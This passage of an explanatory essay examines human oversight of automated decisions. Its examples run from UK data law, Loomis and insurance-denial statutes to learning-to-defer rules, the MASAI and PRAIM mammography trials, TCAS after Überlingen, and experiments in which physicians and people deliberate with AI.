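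The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Organisations can now automate more kinds of decision if they offer safeguards, but the limits are tighter for sensitive data such as health records. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee in November 2025 that the Act and the government's commercial outlook had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making", according to Computer Weekly.

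How much protection remains depends largely on the word "meaningful". In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of both Houses of Parliament, reported that the mere presence of a human in the loop isn't enough. According to Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, the committee wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to form her own objective view rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. His addition matters because even a well-informed reviewer is a reviewer in name only if her manager punishes overrides.

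The committee's standard is not yet law. The committee asked ministers to use their existing powers to write it into the data protection rules, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The same article reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, told the committee it did not consider the privacy challenges "insurmountable under the current legislation". *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026) gives 14 November as the date for the government's reply. The deadline passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

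### American judges and insurers

Wisconsin's Supreme Court set limits on the use of risk scores at sentencing in State v. Loomis in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. The risk-scoring software COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when he sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge a formula its maker kept secret, and that the score described a group of people rather than him.

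The court upheld the sentence. Judges may consider such a score, but they may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They must explain which other factors independently support the sentence, and any report that contains a score must include written warnings about the score's limits.

The trial judge had said he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may well have been right, but nobody could check, because a judge influenced by a score can still cite the defendant's record and the seriousness of the offence as his reasons. The warnings don't seem to be much of a safeguard either, since a similar warning did little to help the crowdworkers who saw COMPAS scores.

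State laws on health insurance are more precise about what the reviewer has to do. An insurer that considers a treatment medically unnecessary won't pay for it, and many patients then go without. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on those grounds. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may do so, and must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. In Arizona, HB 2175 took effect in July 2026. Knight explains in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* that it requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

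Both laws target refusals, so software can still help approve treatment quickly. That makes sense if a wrongful refusal harms a patient more than a wrongful approval costs the insurer. It also leaves physicians fewer cases to review.

Reviewers may still have too many cases to read each one properly. Knight describes reviewers at large insurers who study the most complex cases, check the rest for irregularities and approve the batch, after which the system records a name and a time. She was writing for CureIS Healthcare, a vendor with an interest in the problem, so her article is weak evidence of how common this is. But an example with invented numbers shows how it could happen. Spending ten minutes on each of 2,000 proposed denials a day would occupy about 42 physicians for eight hours each. If the insurer had only five, they would have 72 seconds per case, which is too short to read a complicated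 medical history, whatever the law requires.

### Do oversight rules make bad tools acceptable?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that they can do harm. He argues that people can't reliably carry out the oversight they are assigned, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about an inaccurate or unfair tool by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and so keep a tool it would otherwise have to fix or abandon.

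The first part of Green's argument has good support, though it isn't true everywhere. Reviewers lowered accuracy in many experiments, but child-protection workers in Allegheny County noticed some of the faulty scores. His complaint still holds despite such exceptions, because the policies assume that reviewers will succeed and don't require anyone to check. The second part is harder to test, since nobody knows which tools governments would have dropped if they couldn't cite human oversight. Loomis looks like an example, because the court relied partly on the judge's discretion to justify allowing a formula that neither the judge nor the defendant could inspect.

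Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. This demand is sensible but slow and expensive to meet. Even the Dane County trial, which took years, could not rule out a modest improvement. An agency that had to wait for better evidence than that might never adopt a useful tool, or it might run a small laboratory study with unrepresentative reviewers and treat the question as settled.

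According to Crick, Crootof and colleagues (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that people in these systems have several roles, of which correcting errors is only one. A person may also be there to justify a decision, to be accountable for it, to slow the process down or to deal with the people affected. If so, a poor record of catching errors doesn't show that a human requirement has failed. An insurance reviewer who corrects few errors might still listen to a patient and explain the refusal. But this defends the laws only if lawmakers specify which role they want, and Article 14, for one, leaves that fairly open. It also does little to justify having a nominal reviewer, who might slow the process slightly but can't explain a decision she never considered.

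Critics of Green can also argue for keeping the mandates until something better exists. If a legislature repealed the requirement and changed nothing else, some agencies would presumably keep their flawed tools and drop the reviewers, which would be worse for anyone whose score rests on faulty data. One improvement, suggested by the SCHUFA judgment, would be for courts to examine what actually determined the outcome, so that a person's signature would no longer be enough to justify relying on the tool.

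### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish describes how the person whom such rules put in charge can take the blame for a system they could barely control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its owners at the expense of the nearest human. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light showed only that it had received the signal to close. The operators misjudged the state of the reactor and took much of the blame.

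In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while driving itself. Uber had set the car's emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving, and relied on a safety driver to step in. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

She was partly to blame, because she had been looking away from the road. Someone who agrees to supervise a machine takes on duties, and the prospect of blame may keep them attentive. But blame can improve supervision only where the supervisor could have done better. A test drive can last much longer than people stayed vigilant in the studies Bainbridge cited.

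Clinicians have reason to worry about being in the same position. *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a survey in Romania, asked who would be responsible for an incorrect AI-assisted diagnosis. Respondents could name more than one party, and 77.4% named the clinician, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the healthcare institution. Institutions were named least often, although they usually buy the software and set the workload. The survey measured opinion, and a court might divide liability quite differently.

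However, *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* warns that clinicians who share responsibility with many others may feel less accountable and check the machine's advice less carefully. The law could address both worries by holding each party responsible for what it controlled. The radiologist would answer for missing a tumour that she had time to see, and the hospital for giving her too many images to read properly.

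*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on how people assign responsibility after a diagnostic error. Participants held the hospital less responsible only when a physician had been substantively involved, so a physician's signature alone may not protect a hospital's reputation.

For hospitals that care about public opinion, this is a reason to give physicians a real part in the diagnosis. It also suggests a limit to Elish's argument, since a nominal human reviewer didn't excuse the hospital in the participants' eyes. It doesn't refute her, because an employer or a court can still punish that reviewer whatever the public thinks of the hospital. Patients also can't judge as well as the participants could, because a letter with a physician's name on it looks the same whether she spent twenty minutes on the case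 or approved it in a batch.

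## Which cases can the machine decide, and when may it overrule a person?

The machine can have the last word in some cases and a person in others. A clinic could let software clear the mammograms that look plainly normal and send the rest to a radiologist. This spares her from checking thousands of scans on which the software is almost always right, a job people do badly. It also fits the exploratory finding in the meta-analysis of generative AI that people and machines did better when they handled different parts of a task. But no person looks at the scans the software clears, so a mistake there can go unnoticed for years.

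### When to refer a case

C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, published a rule for this in 1957 and developed it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). A character reader could either name a letter or reject it and leave it to a clerk. Under Chow's rule, the machine decides only when the expected cost of its error is lower than the cost of referring the case. Write p for the chance that the machine's best answer is wrong, E for the cost of a mistake and R for the cost of a referral. The machine should decide when

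p·E < R

If the penalty for a mistake is 20 and the penalty for a referral is 3, the machine should decide every case where its chance of error is below 15%.

Chow's rule charges the same price for every referral. That makes sense if a clerk can read almost any letter, but radiologists make mistakes too, and more of them on some scans than on others. Madras and colleagues, in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), proposed an alternative called learning to defer, in which the system also takes account of how well the person who receives the case is likely to do. If q is her chance of error and T is the cost of her time, the machine should decide when

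p·E < T + q·E

Take three scans with invented numbers. A mistake costs 20 whoever makes it, and the radiologist's time costs 1 per scan.

| Scan | Machine's chance of error | Radiologist's chance of error | Expected cost if the machine decides | Expected cost if she decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image, nothing unusual | 2% | 4% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Scar from an operation she knows about | 30% | 10% | 6 | 3 |
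| Very dense tissue that hides tumours | 30% | 35% | 6 | 8 |

A clinic that used Chow's rule might set the cost of a referral at 3, which covers her time and an average error rate of 10%. The machine would then keep the first scan and refer the other two, because 30% is above the 15% limit. Learning to defer would refer only the second. The machine is just as unsure about the third scan, but the radiologist would do slightly worse on it and her time isn't free. (In practice neither should decide that one from the X-ray, and the clinic would do better to order an ultrasound.)

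The example assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If a missed cancer is much worse than a needless recall, the machine's confidence must be much higher to clear a scan than to flag one.

To estimate q, the system needs past cases that include both the right answer and the person's own answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat deferring as one more option next to the possible diagnoses. The system spreads a total score of 1 over all the options. If s(y) is the score it gives to the correct diagnosis and s(defer) the score it gives to deferring, the penalty for each training case is

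−log s(y) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log s(defer)

So the penalty always encourages the system to put weight on the right diagnosis, but encourages it to put weight on deferring only in the kinds of cases the person gets right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that this penalty is consistent, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it produces the best possible rule. When deferring has no downside of its own and all mistakes count the same, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is more likely to be right than the machine.

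The proof doesn't help a clinic that has only a few hundred past readings from each radiologist. Staff also come and go, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with changes in which experts are available. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds advice for the expert who receives the case.

### How delegation goes wrong

All of these rules depend on the machine's estimate of its own error. A system is well calibrated if it is wrong on about 2% of the scans for which it estimates a 2% chance of error. Suppose it is wrong on 10% of scans like the first one in the table, instead of the estimated 2%. The expected loss from leaving them to the machine is then 2.0 per scan rather than 0.4, so the radiologist should read them, since her expected loss is 1.8. But the scans will still go to the machine, and she won't discover the error because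 she never sees them.

Calibration can also fail when a system moves to new patients or new equipment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 past scans from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service. The software caught 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first human reader, counting some cancers that came to light only later. It also raised slightly more false alarms. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the cut-off. If the clinics had already been using the software to clear scans, they would have been using the wrong cut-off.

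A software update can have the same effect even when it's an improvement. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, the newer version of a commercial system gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. A cut-off that was safe with one version therefore needs to be checked again with the next.

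The remaining problem, which Bainbridge identified, is that if the machine takes the easy cases, people spend all day on hard ones. A radiologist's error rate on a normal mix of scans may be a poor guide to her error rate after six hours of ambiguous ones, and a trainee who never sees ordinary scans will find it harder to learn what they look like. But people tend to overlook very rare things, and cancers are less rare among the remaining scans, so radiologists may miss fewer of them. It's hard to say in advance which effect will be larger.

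### How the Swedish trial assigned its readers

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. This makes them a good place to try a cautious form of delegation, because a clinic can remove one reader and still have a person look at every scan. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) did this in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual two readers or to the following procedure:

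1. The software, Transpara, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Scans with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist. Scans with a score of 10 went to two, and the second could see the first one's assessment.
3. The radiologist saw the score from the start. She read the image by herself, then switched on the software's marks, which pointed to suspicious spots on scans scoring 8 or more.
4. The software put a special flag on roughly the riskiest 1% of scans. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
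5. Radiologists could take difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues. The decision to recall was always a human one.

The software failed to produce a score in 0.7% of cases, and those scans got the usual two readers. The machine therefore decided how much human attention each scan received, but never whether the woman was healthy.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for all the women. The follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026), counted the interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

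| | One or two readers, with AI | Two readers, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Needless recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of needless recalls. The finding on interval cancers is weaker than it looks in the table. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial didn't show that the procedure prevents interval cancers. The procedure still passed the trial's test because the researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for the saved work.

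Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. They count a cancer as caught if screening found it and as missed if it turned up as an interval cancer. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, which brings the total to about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Because the researchers assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number. Later screening would probably have found some of the 65 extra cancers. Others might never have harmed anyone, but finding them still raises the measured sensitivity. Part of the difference could also be luck.

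The details are fairly reassuring on this point. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that hadn't reached the lymph nodes. There were also 23 more in situ cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless, but none of the increase was in the lowest grade.

MASAI tested a package as a whole, so its results don't show what each part contributed. The designers wanted the risk scores to influence the radiologists, expecting them to raise fewer false alarms on scans they knew were low-risk and miss less on those they knew were high-risk. The trial also used one brand of software and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at one reading centre. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, MASAI is so far the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results.

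### Alerts after a dismissal in Germany

The German PRAIM study arranged the work differently. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where two radiologists read every scan independently. For radiologists who used it, the software, Vara, tagged more than half of the scans as normal before anyone had read them. If a radiologist dismissed a scan that Vara rated highly suspicious, an alert marked the region and prompted her to look again. She could accept or reject the suggestion. Vara gave no assessment of scans between the two extremes.

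The alert came only after the radiologist had decided, so it couldn't influence her first reading. In the group with AI, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 diagnosed cancers. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although in principle the other reader could have caught some of them.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, and the recall rate was slightly lower in the AI group. This is weaker evidence than MASAI's because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some of them read the scans tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their old program for the rest, which left too many of the likely cancers in the control group. The researchers corrected for this by giving most weight to the kinds of readings that could easily have ended up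 in either group. The result held up in their checks, but such a correction is still less reliable than random assignment.

In the same study, the median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged normal, 30 seconds for those without a tag and 99 seconds for those with an alert. So delegating the easy scans saves less time than you might expect from their number. In the AI group, 59% of scans had the normal tag, but they took up only about 46% of the radiologists' reading time, going by the average reading times.

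### Leaving some scans unread

The obvious next step is to have nobody read the safest scans. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, trial, analysed the first 80,033 women in MASAI and broke down the AI group by score:

| Score | Scans | Readers | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
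| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

This is enough to apply Chow's rule. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 scans an hour, so she would spend about 100 hours on low-scoring scans for every cancer she found among them. If those hours are worth more than finding one cancer, the software should clear the scans alone. Many health services would probably spend the 100 hours if they had enough radiologists. Many don't have enough, and where reading these scans would mean longer waits for everyone else, they could decide to leave them to the software.

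Human readers also raise false alarms on these scans. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans the AI had tagged normal and found 20 cancers. That is about 94 needless recalls for each cancer, compared with about 6 in the group as a whole. The human veto is terrible if judged by the share of overrides that were right. It's still worth having if missing one cancer is worse than 94 needless recalls and the time spent reading the scans, which isn't an absurd view.

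Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. These figures are estimates, because people did read those scans.

A Spanish trial came closer to testing it. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening* (2026) put the scans of 31,301 women through two procedures. In one, two radiologists read each scan as usual. In the other, AI software cleared the low-risk scans by itself and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Running both let the researchers test delegation while every woman still had the usual two readers.

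With the software, the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. They read only about a third of the scans, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But recalls rose by 14.8%, which exceeded the trial's limit, whereas in the German calculation they fell by about as much. Scans that the software clears don't lead to recalls, so the extra recalls must have come from the scans that people still read. One possible reason for the difference is that in PRAIM the software pointed out suspicious regions only after a radiologist had dismissed the scan. Detection and recalls both rose with ordinary mammograms but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture.

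Before a clinic stops having radiologists read some scans, it needs another way to act on information that isn't in the image. Of the 440 women whom MASAI's radiologists recalled despite a score of 9 or lower, 114 had reported a symptom such as a lump. A program that uses only the X-ray would not have recalled them. European law also restricts fully automated decisions based on health data, and Lång and colleagues cite legal uncertainty as a reason for keeping the final decision with radiologists.

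### Eye screening without a doctor

In 2018, American regulators allowed a machine to make a diagnosis on its own. IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, checks people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness if untreated. A member of staff at an ordinary doctor's practice photographs the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends repeating the test in 12 months, without a doctor having to look at the pictures.

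Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites and compared its answers with those of a specialist reading centre. It detected 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. Both figures exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% set before the trial. In a practice where 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it would find about 87 of them, miss 13 and send 84 people to a specialist unnecessarily.

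Missing 13 in 100 cases is acceptable for a machine that nobody checks mainly because of the safeguards around it. The software is for adults who have diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Anyone who has symptoms such as lasting vision loss, or whose photographs are too poor to analyse, should go straight to a specialist. A positive result leads to an examination by a person rather than to treatment. Patients who test negative are tested again in a year, and the disease usually progresses slowly enough for that to catch most of what the first test missed.

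Many people with diabetes never make the separate appointment for an eye examination, so the machine also shouldn't be compared with a specialist who examines everyone. In Chow's terms, R is high, because a referral often means that nobody examines the patient. R is lower for a mammogram, since the woman has already had her scan and a radiologist can read it without asking her to do anything more.

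In 2025 the British company Skin Analytics obtained a European approval of comparable scope, which allows its program DERM to assess suspicious moles and clear harmless ones without a doctor's review. That year NICE, the body that advises the English health service on treatments, said hospitals could use DERM while the service gathers more evidence. The evidence on black and brown skin was particularly limited, so the problem of changed populations applies to DERM too.

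### The collision over Überlingen

In all these cases, the machine decides when no person has given an answer. Aviation has a rule that lets the machine overrule a person, which was settled only after a disaster.

Large passenger aircraft carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. It exchanges signals with nearby aircraft, calculates how soon each one will be at its closest and, if one is on course to collide, tells the pilots to climb or descend. The two aircraft's systems coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

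On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone, and some of his equipment was out of service for maintenance. About 43 seconds before the collision, he noticed the problem and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system on both planes, told the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

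Germany's accident investigators found that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Russian crew had kept descending against the TCAS instruction. They also blamed the rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory about whether the controller or TCAS took priority. The same conflict had arisen in January 2001, when two Japanese airliners nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb.

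In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets the world's rules for aviation, made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the conflict is over.

The rule was justified partly because the crews had only seconds, too little time to discuss who was right. The task is also narrow, since TCAS only tells pilots how to move up or down to avoid another aircraft. Engineers can also measure how well it works by simulating huge numbers of encounters with and without it and counting the collisions.

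Another reason, which applies to few other machines, is that TCAS works because both aircraft follow it. A controller who doesn't know which instructions the two systems have coordinated can cause a collision by contradicting one of them, even if his own instruction would have worked had everyone followed it. So the rule doesn't require TCAS to be better than controllers at directing traffic in general. The pilot still flies the aircraft and can refuse an instruction in limited cases, such as when climbing would make the aircraft stall.

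### Would machine overrule work in a clinic or a court?

Medicine already lets a machine overrule a person in at least one case. The automated external defibrillators found in railway stations analyse the heart's rhythm and won't deliver a shock unless they find a rhythm that a shock could treat, even if the bystander is sure the patient needs one. The rescuer has only seconds to act, the task is narrow, and manufacturers can test the device on recorded heart rhythms with known answers.

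Mammography meets some of these conditions. Reading a scan is a fairly narrow task, and its results are measurable, though slowly, because a woman who has cancer and isn't recalled will often get a diagnosis within a few years. But nobody has to decide in seconds, and the clinic can ask another radiologist, which takes only a few more minutes.

The trials also give some idea of what would happen if the software could overrule radiologists. In MASAI, the software put its special flag on 655 scans, and radiologists recalled only 38.9% of those women. Automatic recall would have brought in about 400 more, raising the total number of recalls by 36%. Hernström and colleagues take this as a sign of how important the radiologists' final decision was. They may be right, since needless recalls stayed low, but we can't tell from the recall figures alone without knowing how many of the 400 had cancer.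 The same uncertainty applies to the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected in PRAIM. Eisemann and colleagues say these rejections could be either a valuable check or missed chances to find cancers early, and they plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

A clinic could give the machine a smaller power in the meantime. If a radiologist dismisses a scan that the software rates as highly suspicious, the scan could go automatically to a second radiologist. The machine could then overrule the first radiologist's decision to close the case, but it could not recall the woman. At worst this wastes the second radiologist's time, so it needs much less evidence than automatic recall would.

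Bail is a poor candidate for letting a machine overrule a person. A judge has hours rather than seconds, and can often hear from the lawyers again. The task isn't narrow, because the judge may know things that the score leaves out, even if most judges in the mid-Atlantic city used that information badly. The tools are also far less accurate than those in breast screening. Because of the selective labels problem, a court that let high scores jail defendants against the judge's wishes could keep a very bad rule for years without anyone being able to prove the rule was bad.

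A rule that worked only in the defendant's favour would be easier to defend, because its mistakes would be visible. A court could release everyone with the lowest scores, even where the judge would have required cash bail, and know within months how many had missed their hearings or committed new crimes. The rule would still overrule some judges who had good reason to worry, and somebody could get hurt before the results were known, so the court would need to exclude the kinds of cases where harm is most likely, such as domestic violence.

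## Should person and machine confer, or judge separately and compare?

Delegation and machine overrule both settle whose answer counts before anyone looks at the case. The two partnership models, conferring and judging separately, do not settle this until person and machine have both contributed.

Doctors often confer with each other, and many hospitals hold tumour boards where specialists discuss patients with cancer. Yet in 2019 *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* noted how little evidence there was that diagnosing in teams improves accuracy. So tradition is a weak reason for a doctor and a machine to confer rather than judge separately.

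### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) describes two imaginary friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you plan to do and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. Miller surveyed more than 100 people during a talk, and all but three preferred Prudence. Most decision software works like Bluster. Miller proposes evaluative AI, which would work like Prudence.

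His example is the diagnosis of a suspicious patch of skin on a patient's back. The software starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three it rates as likely: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common and usually slow-growing skin cancer) and actinic keratosis (sun damage that can turn into cancer). If the doctor suspects basal cell carcinoma, she can select it. The software then lists the patch's location, its colour, some scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour as evidence against it. She might next select melanoma, see that the shape and the change of colour fit it better, and order a biopsy. Software that only recommended basal cell carcinoma would have given her just the evidence for it.

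Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists to explain why the second list matters. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option didn't do much better. The best trainees jumped to a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it.

A program can calculate the weight of each piece of evidence, which depends on how much more likely the finding is if the diagnosis is right than if it is wrong. If 30% of basal cell carcinomas bleed and 10% of other skin lesions do (invented figures), bleeding favours that diagnosis by three to one. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that does this for images of skin lesions.

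Experiments on evaluative AI have had mixed results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments in which people who saw weighted evidence decided more accurately, and followed wrong advice less often, than people who got a recommendation with an explanation. They also rejected good advice slightly more often. But in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), the approach did not improve decisions, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence. Miller had acknowledged that people who ignore a machine's explanations may ignore its evidence too. He also expected evaluative AI to take more mental effort, and recommends it for fairly important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to think about, which doesn't describe a radiologist's work reading hundreds of mammograms.

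Evaluative AI also doesn't remove recommendations completely. When the software highlights only three of seven diagnoses, it is recommending against the other four, and the doctor may never look at the evidence for one of them.

The machine could also ask the doctor questions, such as why a basal cell carcinoma would have changed colour so recently, and leave her to work out what that implies. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work by Danry and colleagues in which such questions helped people recognise flawed statements.

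### A machine that can change its estimate

Ma and colleagues built a system that lets users argue with it about particular points and can revise its own estimate. They tested it on predictions of whether an American university would admit a graduate applicant. The participants had all got into a graduate programme, but they weren't admissions staff.

The participant first states how many percentage points each fact about the applicant, such as the grades or the recommendation letter, adds to or takes off the chance of admission. Then the system shows its own figures, which come from a statistical model trained on other applications. The two sides discuss the points where they differ in a chat window. A language model, GPT-3.5, writes the system's messages using facts from the statistical model and its data. It also rates the participant's argument from 0 to 1 on qualities such as logic,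 relevance and evidence. The system can then change its figure:

new figure = [(1 − U)·M + S·P] / (1 − U + S)

Here M is the machine's figure, P is the participant's, S is the rated strength of the participant's argument, and U is the machine's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that for an applicant's grades, M is −10 points, P is +5, and U is 0.2. An argument rated 0.4 moves the machine's figure to −5, and one rated 0.8 moves it to −2.5.

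The formula favors arguments that GPT-3.5 rates highly, whether or not they are correct. It is also a weighted average, so discussion can only move the machine's figure closer to the person's.

The experiment had 153 participants. Some deliberated with the system, some received its prediction with an explanation, and the rest worked alone. Each judged four applicants, whom the researchers had chosen because they were hard for both people and the machine to judge. The statistical model was right about 80% of the time in general but only about half the time on these applicants.

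Participants who deliberated were right in 59.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% for those who got explained advice. They did a little better than people working alone, but that difference could be due to chance. Most of the gain over explained advice came from resisting bad advice. When the machine was wrong, 47% of final decisions were wrong after deliberation and 65% after explained advice. When it was right, the two groups made mistakes about equally often.

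That result is encouraging, but it comes from four applicants and a machine that did no better than chance. People who deliberated also switched to the machine's answer in only 23% of disagreements, compared with 51% when they were given advice with an explanation. If a machine is right 90% of the time, rejecting its answer that often could cause many avoidable errors. Ma and colleagues suggest deliberation mainly for cases that both sides find difficult.

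### A machine with a vote

In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) gave a machine the same formal power as the people in a group. They paired 20 English teachers in China, and each pair formed a committee with an AI system called AESER to rank three school essays. All three members first judged the essays separately for 15 minutes. They then presented their rankings, discussed the differences for another 15 minutes and voted, with the majority deciding each place.

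A neural network produced AESER's scores and explanations, but a hidden researcher, following fixed rules, controlled when it asked and answered questions. The teachers thought AESER could make the ranking more objective and fair. In practice it played a secondary role, because it couldn't process what they said or follow the discussion as it moved on. The teachers also disagreed about how a machine should take part in such a group.

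A current language model would probably follow the discussion much better, so the complaint about rigidity may be out of date. But AESER had less power than an equal vote suggests, because its vote could change the outcome only when the two teachers disagreed.

### Physicians who saw the machine's view first or second

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested conferring on diagnoses in a trial of 70 American physicians, almost all in internal medicine, from December 2024 to January 2025. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they had to propose three diagnoses with the findings for and against each, choose the most likely, and suggest up to three next steps.

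The researchers gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a physician. One group of physicians read the model's analysis before writing their own. The other group first answered using ordinary reference works, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise them. In both groups, the system could produce a table of who had proposed each diagnosis, with a criticism of each. The physician could then discuss the case freely with the system.

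In one of these discussions, a physician objected that the model's analysis included a fever the case description didn't mention. The model's reply corrected the error. The patient felt feverish, but a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C) is below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F (38 °C). The reply also included a note that this affected how to interpret the other symptoms. A fever makes infection more likely, so the mistake could have distorted the rest of the diagnosis.

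Physicians scored 75% on average with ordinary references, 82% when the model's view came second and 85% when it came first. The model alone scored 87%, not significantly different from either group that used it. The difference between the two orders could also be due to chance, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a gap of about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the model's view first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 16. This result does not fit the common advice to have people record their own judgement first.

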